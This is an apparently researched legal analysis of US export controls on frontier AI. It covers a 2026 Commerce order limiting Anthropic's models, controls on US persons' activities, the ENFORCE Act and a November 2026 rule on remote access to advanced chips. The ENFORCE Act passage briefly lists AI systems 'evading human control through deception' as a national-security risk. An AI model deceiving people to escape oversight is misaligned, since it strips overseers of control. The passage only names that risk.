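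Legion LegalTech, an American company with a product built on Fable 5 and employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Act and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and asked the court to set it aside. Anthropic did not join the case. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed the need for most of what Legion was asking for, and no court appears to have decided whether hosted access is an export. The Act's limits on judicial review, covered in a later section, might have stopped the case anyway.

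Commerce does not seem to have sent another developer a similar order, although such letters can remain confidential. It may not have needed to, since OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners on 26 June at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In July, a member of the House committee asked Kessler what would make the next laboratory come forward, and he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

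Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard.

### Identifying users

The published accounts of the 12 June letter do not mention any duty to report users, recipients of weights or training runs. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* describes how to apply for a licence through BIS's online system. BIS would have learned from an application who wanted the models and for what purpose, but the reports describe negotiations and no applications. BIS also could not learn about foreign users from the service itself, because it was switched off.

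To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed passports or immigration papers from a customer base that it put at hundreds of millions of people. The order depended on each user's citizenship or immigration status. An internet address gives a rough idea of where a user is, and a payment card may show where the user banks, but neither shows whether someone in Chicago is a citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a student on a visa.

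Even a small error rate in identity checks could have led to large penalties. Suppose a service has one million users, 10% of them foreign persons, and its identity check misses 1% of those, or 1,000 people. If BIS treated each as one violation and imposed the 2025 maximum of $374,474, the total would be about $374 million. BIS would be unlikely to go that far, but honest mistakes count as violations, so a careful company has good reason to block everyone until its checks are very reliable.

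Often the provider doesn't know who the user is. If an American software company builds Fable 5 into a sales tool, every prompt might reach Anthropic from the company's server in Ohio, even when the person typing is a German employee of one of the company's customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every direct and indirect connection to the models and to find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use them. Anthropic would have had to rely on its business customers to check their own users and vouch for them.

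If access were an export, the results of those checks would be export records, which BIS can demand. BIS could then obtain something close to a register of users without writing a reporting rule. But that register would list people who send prompts, most of whom never have access to the weights, and BIS could not use it to identify who could steal or leak them.

### What Anthropic agreed to report

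The government did get a list of customers for Mythos 5, attached to the 26 June letter, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. An American company is not a foreign person, so under the order's terms the approved companies needed permission only for their foreign staff and for use abroad. In effect, Commerce was using a power over exports to approve domestic customers one by one. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, releasing its model to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", in words that Mayer Brown quotes.

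The withdrawal came with commitments from Anthropic, one of which resembles a reporting duty. Spencer Fane lists three in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. The exact terms are not public. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

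Anthropic promises more in its own announcement. It says it will notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, share its threat reports with them before publishing, and give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials would therefore hear about such a model before its release, but not necessarily before or during training, and might never hear about one that Anthropic trained and kept for internal use. The announcement includes no promise to report who holds copies of the weights.

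These promises resemble the bargains BIS makes with encryption exporters and approved data centres, except that those companies can read the terms in the regulations before deciding whether to accept them. Anthropic negotiated while its best models were offline under an order that Commerce might not have been able to defend in court. Lutnick seemed satisfied with the result, saying "They've done what we asked" in a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

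## Controls on the activities of US persons

BIS can regulate the activities of US persons even when nothing is exported, which avoids Commerce's main legal difficulty in the Anthropic case, identifying an export. For example, an American engineer who trains a model in Shanghai on Chinese chips may need a US licence for her work. But AI is not among the subjects this power covers, so BIS must first connect her work to a weapon or an intelligence service.

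### The subjects Congress listed

BIS has turned most of the six subjects in section 4812(a)(2) of the U.S. Code into prohibitions in section 744.6 of the EAR. The right-hand column below follows the August 2026 text of *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| Subject in the Act | Where section 744.6 applies |
|---|---|
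| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except those on an exempt list |
| Missiles | Countries of missile-technology concern, and those under a unilateral US embargo |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide |
| Whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors | Countries outside the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on such goods |
| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | No prohibition in this section |
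| Foreign military, security or intelligence services | Military intelligence only, in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries that the US embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted US persons' help with weapons of mass destruction since 1991, according to its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The 2018 Act added "foreign military intelligence services", and BIS wrote them into section 744.6 in January 2021. In December 2022 Congress changed the phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", so the Act now also covers armed forces, security services and civilian intelligence agencies. Of these, BIS's rule still covers only military intelligence, as the table shows.

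Under section 4813(d), the President must require US persons to get a licence before they move the listed items, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". They also need a licence for "other activities that may support the design, development, production, use" or upkeep of those items.

Section 4813(d) lists weapons, precursor plants and maritime projects, but not foreign services such as intelligence services. Section 4813(e) lets Commerce notify US persons that an activity needs a licence, but it refers back to the kinds of support described in section 4813(d). BIS nevertheless wrote in 2024 that section 4813(d) also covered foreign services. It can defend that reading because the list begins with the word "include" and section 4812(b) separately directs the President to regulate all the activities in section 4812(a)(2). But someone who received a notice about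 work for a foreign intelligence service could argue that the notice power covers only support for the listed items.

### What counts as support

Section 744.6 applies to US persons anywhere in the world. An American company's Irish subsidiary is not a US person, but the subsidiary's American employees are.

None of them may "support" a listed end use or end user without a licence. Support means any of the following:

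- sending an item that is outside the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will go to a listed use or user;
- transferring such an item within a foreign country, with the same knowledge;
- facilitating either of these;
- "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed use or user.

Training or tuning a model for someone is a service, so the clause on contracts, services and employment covers it. BIS's examples under that clause include financing, storage and negotiation, which suggests that a fairly remote contribution can be covered.

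Read literally, the knowledge test requires only that the engineer know her work may help military intelligence, not that it will. The EAR's general definition of knowledge also applies. A court might require more, because almost any skilled work could conceivably benefit an intelligence agency.

The current definition of a military-intelligence end user covers intelligence organizations within a country's armed services or national guard, but not civilian intelligence agencies or ordinary army units that want help with their supplies. Other departments may restrict assistance to these groups. Section 744.6 does not apply where State, Energy or the Treasury already requires a licence or prohibits the activity, and State's rules on defence services cover much of the help that Americans might give a foreign army.

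BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications to support military intelligence. It must deny applications to support weapons-related activities if the support would make a material contribution to them.

BIS can also extend the licence requirement by notice, to one person or to all US persons, if an activity "could involve" support for a listed use or user. BIS can give an individual notice by phone if a senior licensing official confirms it in writing within two working days. A notice to the public must appear in the Federal Register. As with other "is informed" notices, anyone notified then needs a licence, regardless of what they knew before. A person who receives no notice must still follow the ordinary rule.

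### Advanced chips and the October 2022 notice

BIS made its most ambitious use of this power in October 2022, when it notified all US persons that they needed a licence for certain work that helped China make advanced chips. Chips are not on the Act's list, so BIS relied on the theory, still stated in section 744.6, that the work "could involve 'support' for the weapons of mass destruction-related end uses". BIS required a licence because the help might eventually contribute to a weapon, without claiming that a chip factory was a weapons programme or that any particular engineer knew of one.

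The current version covers items outside the EAR that are going to, or moving within, Macau or a D:5 country, in three situations:

- The US person knows that any such item will be used to develop or produce chips at a local company's factory that makes advanced ones.
- The item is of a kind on the electronics part of the control list, such as chipmaking equipment or software, and the US person does not know whether the local company's factory makes advanced chips.
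- The item is one of several specified types of chipmaking equipment, whoever will use it.

The licence requirement applies to people who authorize a delivery, carry it out or service the items. Clerical staff and published information are exempt.

In response to the notice, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American employees that month to stop serving customers in China. A year later BIS narrowed the restriction to avoid "unduly undermining the ability of U.S. persons to work for" American and allied companies, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* adds that the revision put earlier agency guidance into the regulation. An individual American can now do this work for a company based in the United States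 or a listed partner country, unless owners from Macau or a D:5 country hold a majority. The exemption does not cover companies, so an American employer still has to comply. The individuals most affected are now Americans who work for Chinese firms.

BIS could issue a similar notice for AI to inform US persons that training large models for Chinese companies might support a weapons programme. The factual case would be at least as strong as it was for chips, because developers already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

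The chip notice is a weaker precedent than it appears, though. It covers the delivery and servicing of goods, and BIS did not extend it to every job at a Chinese chip company. No court appears to have ruled on the theory behind it. The Act refers to activities relating to "specific" weapons, and a chip factory that might one day supply a weapons programme is only loosely connected to any specific weapon. The theory also has no obvious limit, since steel and electricity contribute to weapons too.

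### The July 2024 proposal

In July 2024 BIS proposed to use the wider wording that Congress had added. The main proposal would have required US persons to get a licence before supporting:

- military end users of Macau and D:5 countries, including mercenaries and other private forces;
- the production of certain military and dual-use goods for those users;
- intelligence agencies of 45 countries, civilian as well as military, and anyone performing intelligence functions for them.

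Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), a companion proposal, dealt with foreign security services.

BIS's examples of work that could need a licence included helping an electronics company in a targeted country develop chips that the country's armed forces had ordered, and providing information technology services for an intelligence agency's ordinary business. Under that approach, an American who tuned a scheduling assistant for a Chinese civilian intelligence agency would probably have needed a licence.

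BIS also proposed to exclude activities relating to published software and fundamental research, and called this its longstanding policy. The exclusion would matter for open-weight models, but the current regulation does not clearly contain it. Section 744.6 exempts published information from the chip notice but not from the main prohibitions. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* applies the restriction on proliferation projects even when the software is public. An American who tunes a downloaded open-weight model for a Chinese military-intelligence bureau could cite BIS's 2024 description of its policy, but not the text of the rule. Relying on that description would be risky, especially since the bureau is unlikely to publish the tuned model.

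BIS does not appear to have adopted the main proposal or formally withdrawn it. Comments closed on 27 September 2024. As of August 2026, BIS had last amended section 744.6 in January 2025, and Miller & Chevalier's review of BIS's work through mid-2026 does not mention the proposal. BIS had planned to put its controls on intelligence agencies in a new section 744.24. In November 2026 it used that number for its rule on remote access to chips, as the National Law Review reported, so it would at least have to renumber that section before adopting the proposal.

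### The May 2025 statement on AI training

On 13 May 2025, the day the administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how the existing rules apply to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, for example to a foreign data-centre company, knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
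2. Someone transfers advanced chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use, knowing that the new user will train models for such a party.
3. A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will be used for or may assist the training of models for such a party.

A Chinese headquarters is not enough to trigger a licence in any of these cases. The sentence that introduces the list limits all three to situations where there is "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. It is easy to miss this in the paragraph on US persons, which mentions only knowledge about the training. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) includes the condition in its summary, and Mondaq describes the training of models for Chinese companies as a red flag. (For large amounts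 of rented computing, the November 2026 rule dropped the need for a link to weapons or military intelligence, as the next section explains.)

Most of the statement is about American chips, but its paragraph on US persons does not mention them. An engineer who is a US person can therefore be providing support even when training a model on Chinese hardware.

The statement also covers more countries than the military-intelligence prohibition in section 744.6. Lebanon, for instance, is in Country Group D:5 but is not covered by that prohibition, so an American who trains a model for a Lebanese company would need a licence under section 744.6 only if there were a link to weapons. Conversely, BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, but section 744.6 still named it that August.

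Section 744.6 covers any service and does not use the word "training", so someone who did a small tuning job would not gain much by arguing that it was not training. The argument would rest on BIS's definition of training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while an optimization algorithm improves its output. Tuning works the same way, but usually with much less data.

The statement cannot create a licence requirement by itself. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that the guidance documents BIS issued that day are not official rules. BIS posted the statement on its website, which is not one of the ways section 744.6 allows it to notify the public.

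The guidance BIS issued in May 2025 can make a violation easier to prove. Suppose an American consultancy trains a model for a Chinese company without asking who will use it, and the user turns out to be a military-intelligence bureau. In 2024, the consultancy could have argued that it had no particular reason to ask. BIS can now answer that it warned companies about this kind of work, published a list of warning signs and told them not to "self-blind". A consultancy that still asks nothing will have trouble explaining why.

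BIS separately warned that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies have not broken any rule.

### One engineer and two employers

Suppose an American engineer in Hangzhou tunes models for a Chinese AI company. The company trained the models itself on Chinese chips and keeps the weights private, and nothing she works with is subject to the EAR. The company sells an analysis tool to an intelligence bureau of the Chinese military. She tunes the model inside the tool and has seen the contract.

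A US person who knows that her job assists a military-intelligence end user in China needs a licence. BIS would presumably refuse one, so in practice she has to stop. If she carries on after learning about the rule, she risks criminal prosecution.

Her position is less clear if she works only on the company's translation app for tourists. Selling to a military-intelligence bureau does not obviously make the company a military-intelligence end user, so BIS would have to show that her work may assist or benefit the bureau. BIS could probably show this if the company reuses her improvements in the bureau's tool. If the two products have nothing in common, BIS would have to argue that she benefits the bureau by making its supplier stronger. That argument stretches the rule's wording, but the wording is loose enough that a careful lawyer might tell her to ask BIS for an opinion or find another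 job.

She then moves to a Chinese clothing retailer and tunes a model that recommends shoes. She does not need a licence, although the retailer is headquartered in a D:5 country. The May 2025 statement still gives her a reason to ask whether anyone else will use the model and to record the answer. If she later learns that the retailer has begun supplying the model to the intelligence bureau, she needs a licence to continue.

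Small changes to the first job, where she tunes the bureau's tool, can produce different results:

| Change to the facts | Result under section 744.6 |
|---|---|
| The engineer is French and lives in Hangzhou | No licence, because she is not a US person |
| The engineer is French and works remotely from Seattle | Licence needed, because she is in the United States |
| The customer is a civilian intelligence agency | No licence under the military-intelligence prohibition; the 2024 proposal would have required one |
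| The customer is an army supply unit | No licence under the same prohibition, though State's rules might apply |
| The engineer doesn't know about the bureau, but BIS notifies her that her work could support it | Licence needed |

### Reports from US persons

Section 744.6 does not require anyone to file a report. BIS would gain little by requiring reports only on work that already needs a licence, because people who comply will have described that work in their applications and violators are unlikely to report it.

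A useful reporting requirement would also have to cover lawful work. BIS could require US persons to report when they train or tune large models for any party headquartered in a D:5 country, and to give the client's name, the purpose and the amount of computing. It would rely on section 4813(a)(8), the power to require information "necessary to carry out" the Act. BIS could argue that it cannot identify the clients who work for military intelligence unless it also knows about the others. This argument is fairly strong because the control already exists and BIS has publicly identified this work as a risk.

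BIS could also start with a notice that such training needs a licence, then issue a general licence to everyone on the condition that they file reports, as it did for transistor technology. But the notice would face the same objections as the chip precedent, so acting directly under section 4813(a)(8) may be safer for BIS.

Either report would cover some training runs that BIS cannot reach through its power over items. For example, an American engineer in Hangzhou would have to report a run that used only Chinese chips, software and data. But a Chinese laboratory could avoid the report by keeping US persons off the project, and many employ none anyway. BIS would therefore learn about only the small part of Chinese developers' work that involves Americans.

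BIS could use the same power to require limited reporting on who receives weights. Since BIS dropped the special rule for models trained abroad, a model trained in Singapore is generally outside the EAR. But an American employee there who sends its closed weights to a military-intelligence bureau in China is providing "support," because she is shipping an item between foreign countries for a listed user. BIS could ask US persons to report when they send weights to recipients in Country Group D:5, again on the argument that reports would help it find the dangerous cases. A reporting requirement would be much harder to justify for weights that an American sends from Singapore to a hospital in Japan.

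The Act's list limits all of these reports. To require a report on every large training run, BIS would have to treat any sufficiently capable model as possible support for a weapon, regardless of who trained it or why. The list refers to "foreign" services and "foreign" maritime projects but not to "foreign" weapons. This gives BIS a possible basis for covering training inside the United States, which a later section discusses.

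### The ENFORCE Act

Congress has considered adding AI to the list. In May 2024, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Under the bill, the President "may control" US persons' activities relating to "specific covered artificial intelligence systems" and to emerging and foundational technologies that officials had identified as essential to national security. The bill would also have let Commerce require licences to export covered systems.

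The bill defined an AI system to include its weights. A system would be covered at first if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The examples were:

- making it much easier to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
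- evading human control through deception.

The bill would not have exempted systems that had safeguards against misuse. It set no compute threshold and would have given Commerce a year to write a permanent definition.

The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

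The software industry association SIIA objected that licences work poorly for AI because engineers keep adjusting the systems. Its *Letter Re Markup of H.R. 8315* (2024) described covered systems as "constantly learning and adapting". This description overstates the problem, because a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer changes them. Still, a licence for one version might not suit the next. The objection is weaker against a reporting duty, since a developer can update a report without waiting for permission.

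The bill's supporters disagreed about what existing law allowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) claimed that BIS did not have "clear legal authority" to control transfers of AI systems. The law firm Snell & Wilmer wrote in *The ENFORCE Act* that BIS ["arguably lacks"] such authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* described the bill more modestly, as clarifying that BIS's power extends to weights.

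The bill is weak evidence that BIS lacked authority over exports of weights. As with the Remote Access Security Act, legislators may only have wanted to settle a doubt, and eight months later BIS controlled weights under the existing Export Control Reform Act. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court also warned against reading much into bills that fail.

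The doubt about BIS's authority is better founded for US persons' activities, mainly because the list in section 4812(a)(2) omits AI. The bill would have added AI in a new sentence beginning "In addition". BIS's May 2025 statement is consistent with this, because it requires a link to weapons or military intelligence.

Section 744.6 already requires an American to obtain a licence, wherever she works, if she knows that her work may assist a biological weapons programme. The committee therefore overstated the problem when it claimed that BIS had "no way" to respond if Americans helped Chinese laboratories build AI that could produce biological weapons. The gap concerns Americans who build a dangerous general-purpose model without knowing of any such programme.

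The bill's text was also much broader than its sponsors' examples, which concerned sales to China and work with Chinese laboratories. It would have let the President require a licence for a US person anywhere to engage in activities that "may support the design, development, production, use" of a covered system, and it did not mention a foreign customer or partner. Read literally, that includes an American company training a model in Texas for its own use. BIS could then have required a report on the training run in carrying out an express power over AI development, a power the current Act does not give it.

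## Computing power sold as a service and the November 2026 rule

A developer can train a model on rented chips by sending its code and data over the internet to someone else's data centre, then downloading the weights when the run is finished. For most of the past two decades, BIS took the view that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could apparently rent advanced chips that it was not allowed to buy.

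Under a BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also adds several duties to collect and report information. BIS will learn a good deal about chips and customers from the reports, but none of them has to mention a training run.

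### The cloud advisory opinions

A company that is unsure whether the EAR cover its business can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

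BIS relied on the fact that export controls apply to items. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS explained that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stay in the provider's building, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations.

BIS reasoned similarly about software. It found no export when a company ran software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, Anthropic's foreign customers were not receiving an export of Fable 5 when they sent it prompts in June 2026.

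The opinions do not cover everything a customer does with a rented machine. If a customer in Singapore trains a closed model on chips in Texas and downloads the weights, the weights leave the United States, and that is an export even though the rental is not. (Since BIS removed entry 4E091, most such exports need no licence.)

*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) reports that cloud companies have relied on BIS's view for nearly twenty years in designing their compliance systems.

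### Renting what a company cannot buy

The worldwide licence requirement that BIS introduced in 2023 covers advanced chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese customers had no need to smuggle chips if they could lawfully rent computing power abroad.

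The 2023 wording did not settle that question. A chip that a Malaysian company buys and installs in its own building is in one sense for that company, but it is also for the Chinese customer who will use it.

BIS had begun to address the problem before November 2026. Its January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) made some licences conditional on recipients screening their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May in which BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

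The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November rule but announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it has knowledge that the items are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". This requirement applies only if the access is to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or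 a D:5 country.

No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. It can also impose the licence requirement through an "is informed" notice. The rule covers data centres in any foreign country but not chips located in the United States, which the next section discusses.

TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

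An Nvidia H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. An aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 equals about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, based on the more exact figure of 15,832 per chip in the National Law Review article.

That is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP a year that a customer could have received without a licence under the low-volume exception in BIS's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The table applies both limits to other hardware, using the National Law Review article's performance figures.

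| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within 12,000,000 TPP | Most units within 26,900,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 | 747 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 | 498 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 6 |

The 2025 exception's limit applied to chips delivered in a year, so a customer could have built up a larger stock over several years. The new threshold applies to the capacity a data centre makes available and does not reset each January.

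The new threshold is also far below what a developer needs for a frontier training run. 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieve 40% of that, they perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. By the usual formula, that is enough to train a 40-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, reaching the 10²⁶ operations in the old control on weights would take more than ten years.

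BIS may have chosen a low threshold because it also wanted to restrict running finished models, which can take far fewer chips than training them. A low threshold also makes it harder for customers to avoid the rule by understating their needs.

The threshold measures capacity, so it is a poor indicator of how much computing a customer does. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year stays below it while doing about 45 times as much computing.

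The Bureau of Industry and Security also left some doubt about whose access to add together. Its preamble to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", but law firms' summaries of the regulation refer to "companies". If the total covers all such customers, two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold, so a cautious operator will count their access together.

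### Linked sites and indirect customers

BIS adds up the access that a customer gets across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that digital links count as well as physical ones, and suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. But a customer that rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected companies would apparently stay below the threshold at both.

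The rule also covers access through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre customer outside the D:5 countries can trigger the requirement if it trains or helps train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one.

Providing models could cover much ordinary business. If a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to run a chatbot and a Chinese carmaker subscribes to it, the developer is arguably providing a model to a D:5 company, even though the carmaker uses a tiny share of the chips. BIS may have meant to cover only customers that hand over a copy of the model, or to count only the capacity that serves the D:5 company, but neither point is clear from the summaries of the rule.

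The new control applies alongside the 2023 one. In the preamble, BIS states that the older requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" exports received by Chinese companies. BIS also considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it, even indirectly, or is its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that the company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) suggests that this may put at risk the rental of bare-metal servers, which a provider dedicates to a single customer.

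The table shows how the two controls would apply to H100s in Norway, assuming the supplier knows the facts when it ships the chips.

| Customer's arrangement | New control | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips | Licence needed | Not triggered |
| The subsidiary rents 300 chips at a site that has only 500 | Not triggered | Licence needed |
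| The subsidiary rents 500 chips at each of two linked sites with 5,000 each | Licence needed | Not triggered |
| A French company rents 1,000 of 10,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese bank | Licence needed | Not triggered |

The second row matters because the older control has no minimum size, so it applies to a small data centre with one dominant Chinese customer as well as to a large one.

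### Chips already abroad

Most data centres take on customers after their chips arrive, so a control that applied only at shipment would miss many of those customers. BIS therefore treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence. If the Norwegian operator bought its chips for European customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it must first apply to BIS for a licence.

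The duty falls on whoever has the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that this includes a company that took no part in the original shipment. An operator also cannot avoid the duty by building the chips into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but BIS made that allowance unavailable to anyone who knows of a prohibited use.

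Data centres that were already selling a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get the licence they need to continue. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that it is reasonable to assume the term includes anything over 12,000,000 TPP.

The operator has to obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it. Applications took an average of 62 days to process in 2025, so an operator that applied after 17 December 2026 would probably miss the deadline.

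BIS warns that operators who continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions may worry a foreign company more than a fine, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon struggle to compete. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

### The exception for recommender systems

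BIS excluded computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that also generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 1,000 chips to run a system that selects which shoes to show shoppers, but not if the same system also generates the product descriptions.

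To rely on the exception, the supplier must send information about the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also found a conflict in the text. The regulation excludes qualifying systems, but in the preamble BIS writes that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

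### What companies must collect and report

The rule creates four duties to collect or pass on information, besides the information that goes into licence applications.

| Duty | Who must act | What the information covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Supplier, using the foreign data centre's own screening | The data centre's customers and who owns or controls them | Supplier keeps it and must be able to give it to BIS |
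| Notice of the restriction | Supplier shipping without a licence | The need for BIS authorization if the use later changes, and BIS's guidance on customer checks | Recipient of the chips, in writing |
| Recommender report | Supplier relying on the exception | The customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks carried out | BIS |
| Monthly report | Supplier of chips to US-headquartered companies in five countries | The parties, destination, products, TPP, quantities and dates | BIS |

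The customer checks are the most demanding duty. A chip supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Singapore company has a large Chinese minority shareholder, the supplier needs to know about the shareholder even if the licence requirement doesn't cover the company.

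If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the supplier is presumed to have "knowledge" of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS has limited means of compelling a foreign data centre to answer questions, but making chip supplies depend on the answers gives the data centre a commercial reason to provide them. BIS used a similar approach with foundries, which must vouch for chip designers that the government knows less about.

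The notice gives BIS no information, but it would help in a prosecution because an operator that has received a written warning can't easily claim it didn't know a new tenant might require a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must also explain that the company changing the use has to get the licence.

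The monthly reports come from a separate part of the rule. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. It exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, if the supplier reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The reports include every party's role and ultimate parent, any additional end users, and each product's name, stock code and TPP (National Law Review, 2026).

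The rule also limits the ways foundries can avoid treating a chip as controlled. That may lead more designers to seek approval from BIS, but it has little to do with how anyone uses the finished chips.

### Whether any of this would reveal a training run

BIS could use the monthly reports to estimate how large a training run a company could carry out. Suppose an American cloud company receives 20,000 H100s in Malaysia. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, as many as the hypothetical frontier model in the first section needed. But the report covers deliveries, and the company does not have to update it when it starts using the chips for something else. BIS therefore would not learn whether the company was training one large model, training a hundred small ones or answering customers' questions.

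The recommender report gives the purpose of the computing, but only for systems that BIS has decided are harmless. It includes the customer's capacity but not the size or timing of any run.

Licence applications come closer to giving BIS advance notice of a training run. An operator that wants to serve a Chinese developer has to tell BIS who the customer is and what it will do, and a frank answer might disclose that the developer plans to train a model. But an operator would have to apply only for customers with a D:5 connection, and a developer that could get chips elsewhere might prefer not to be named in an application.

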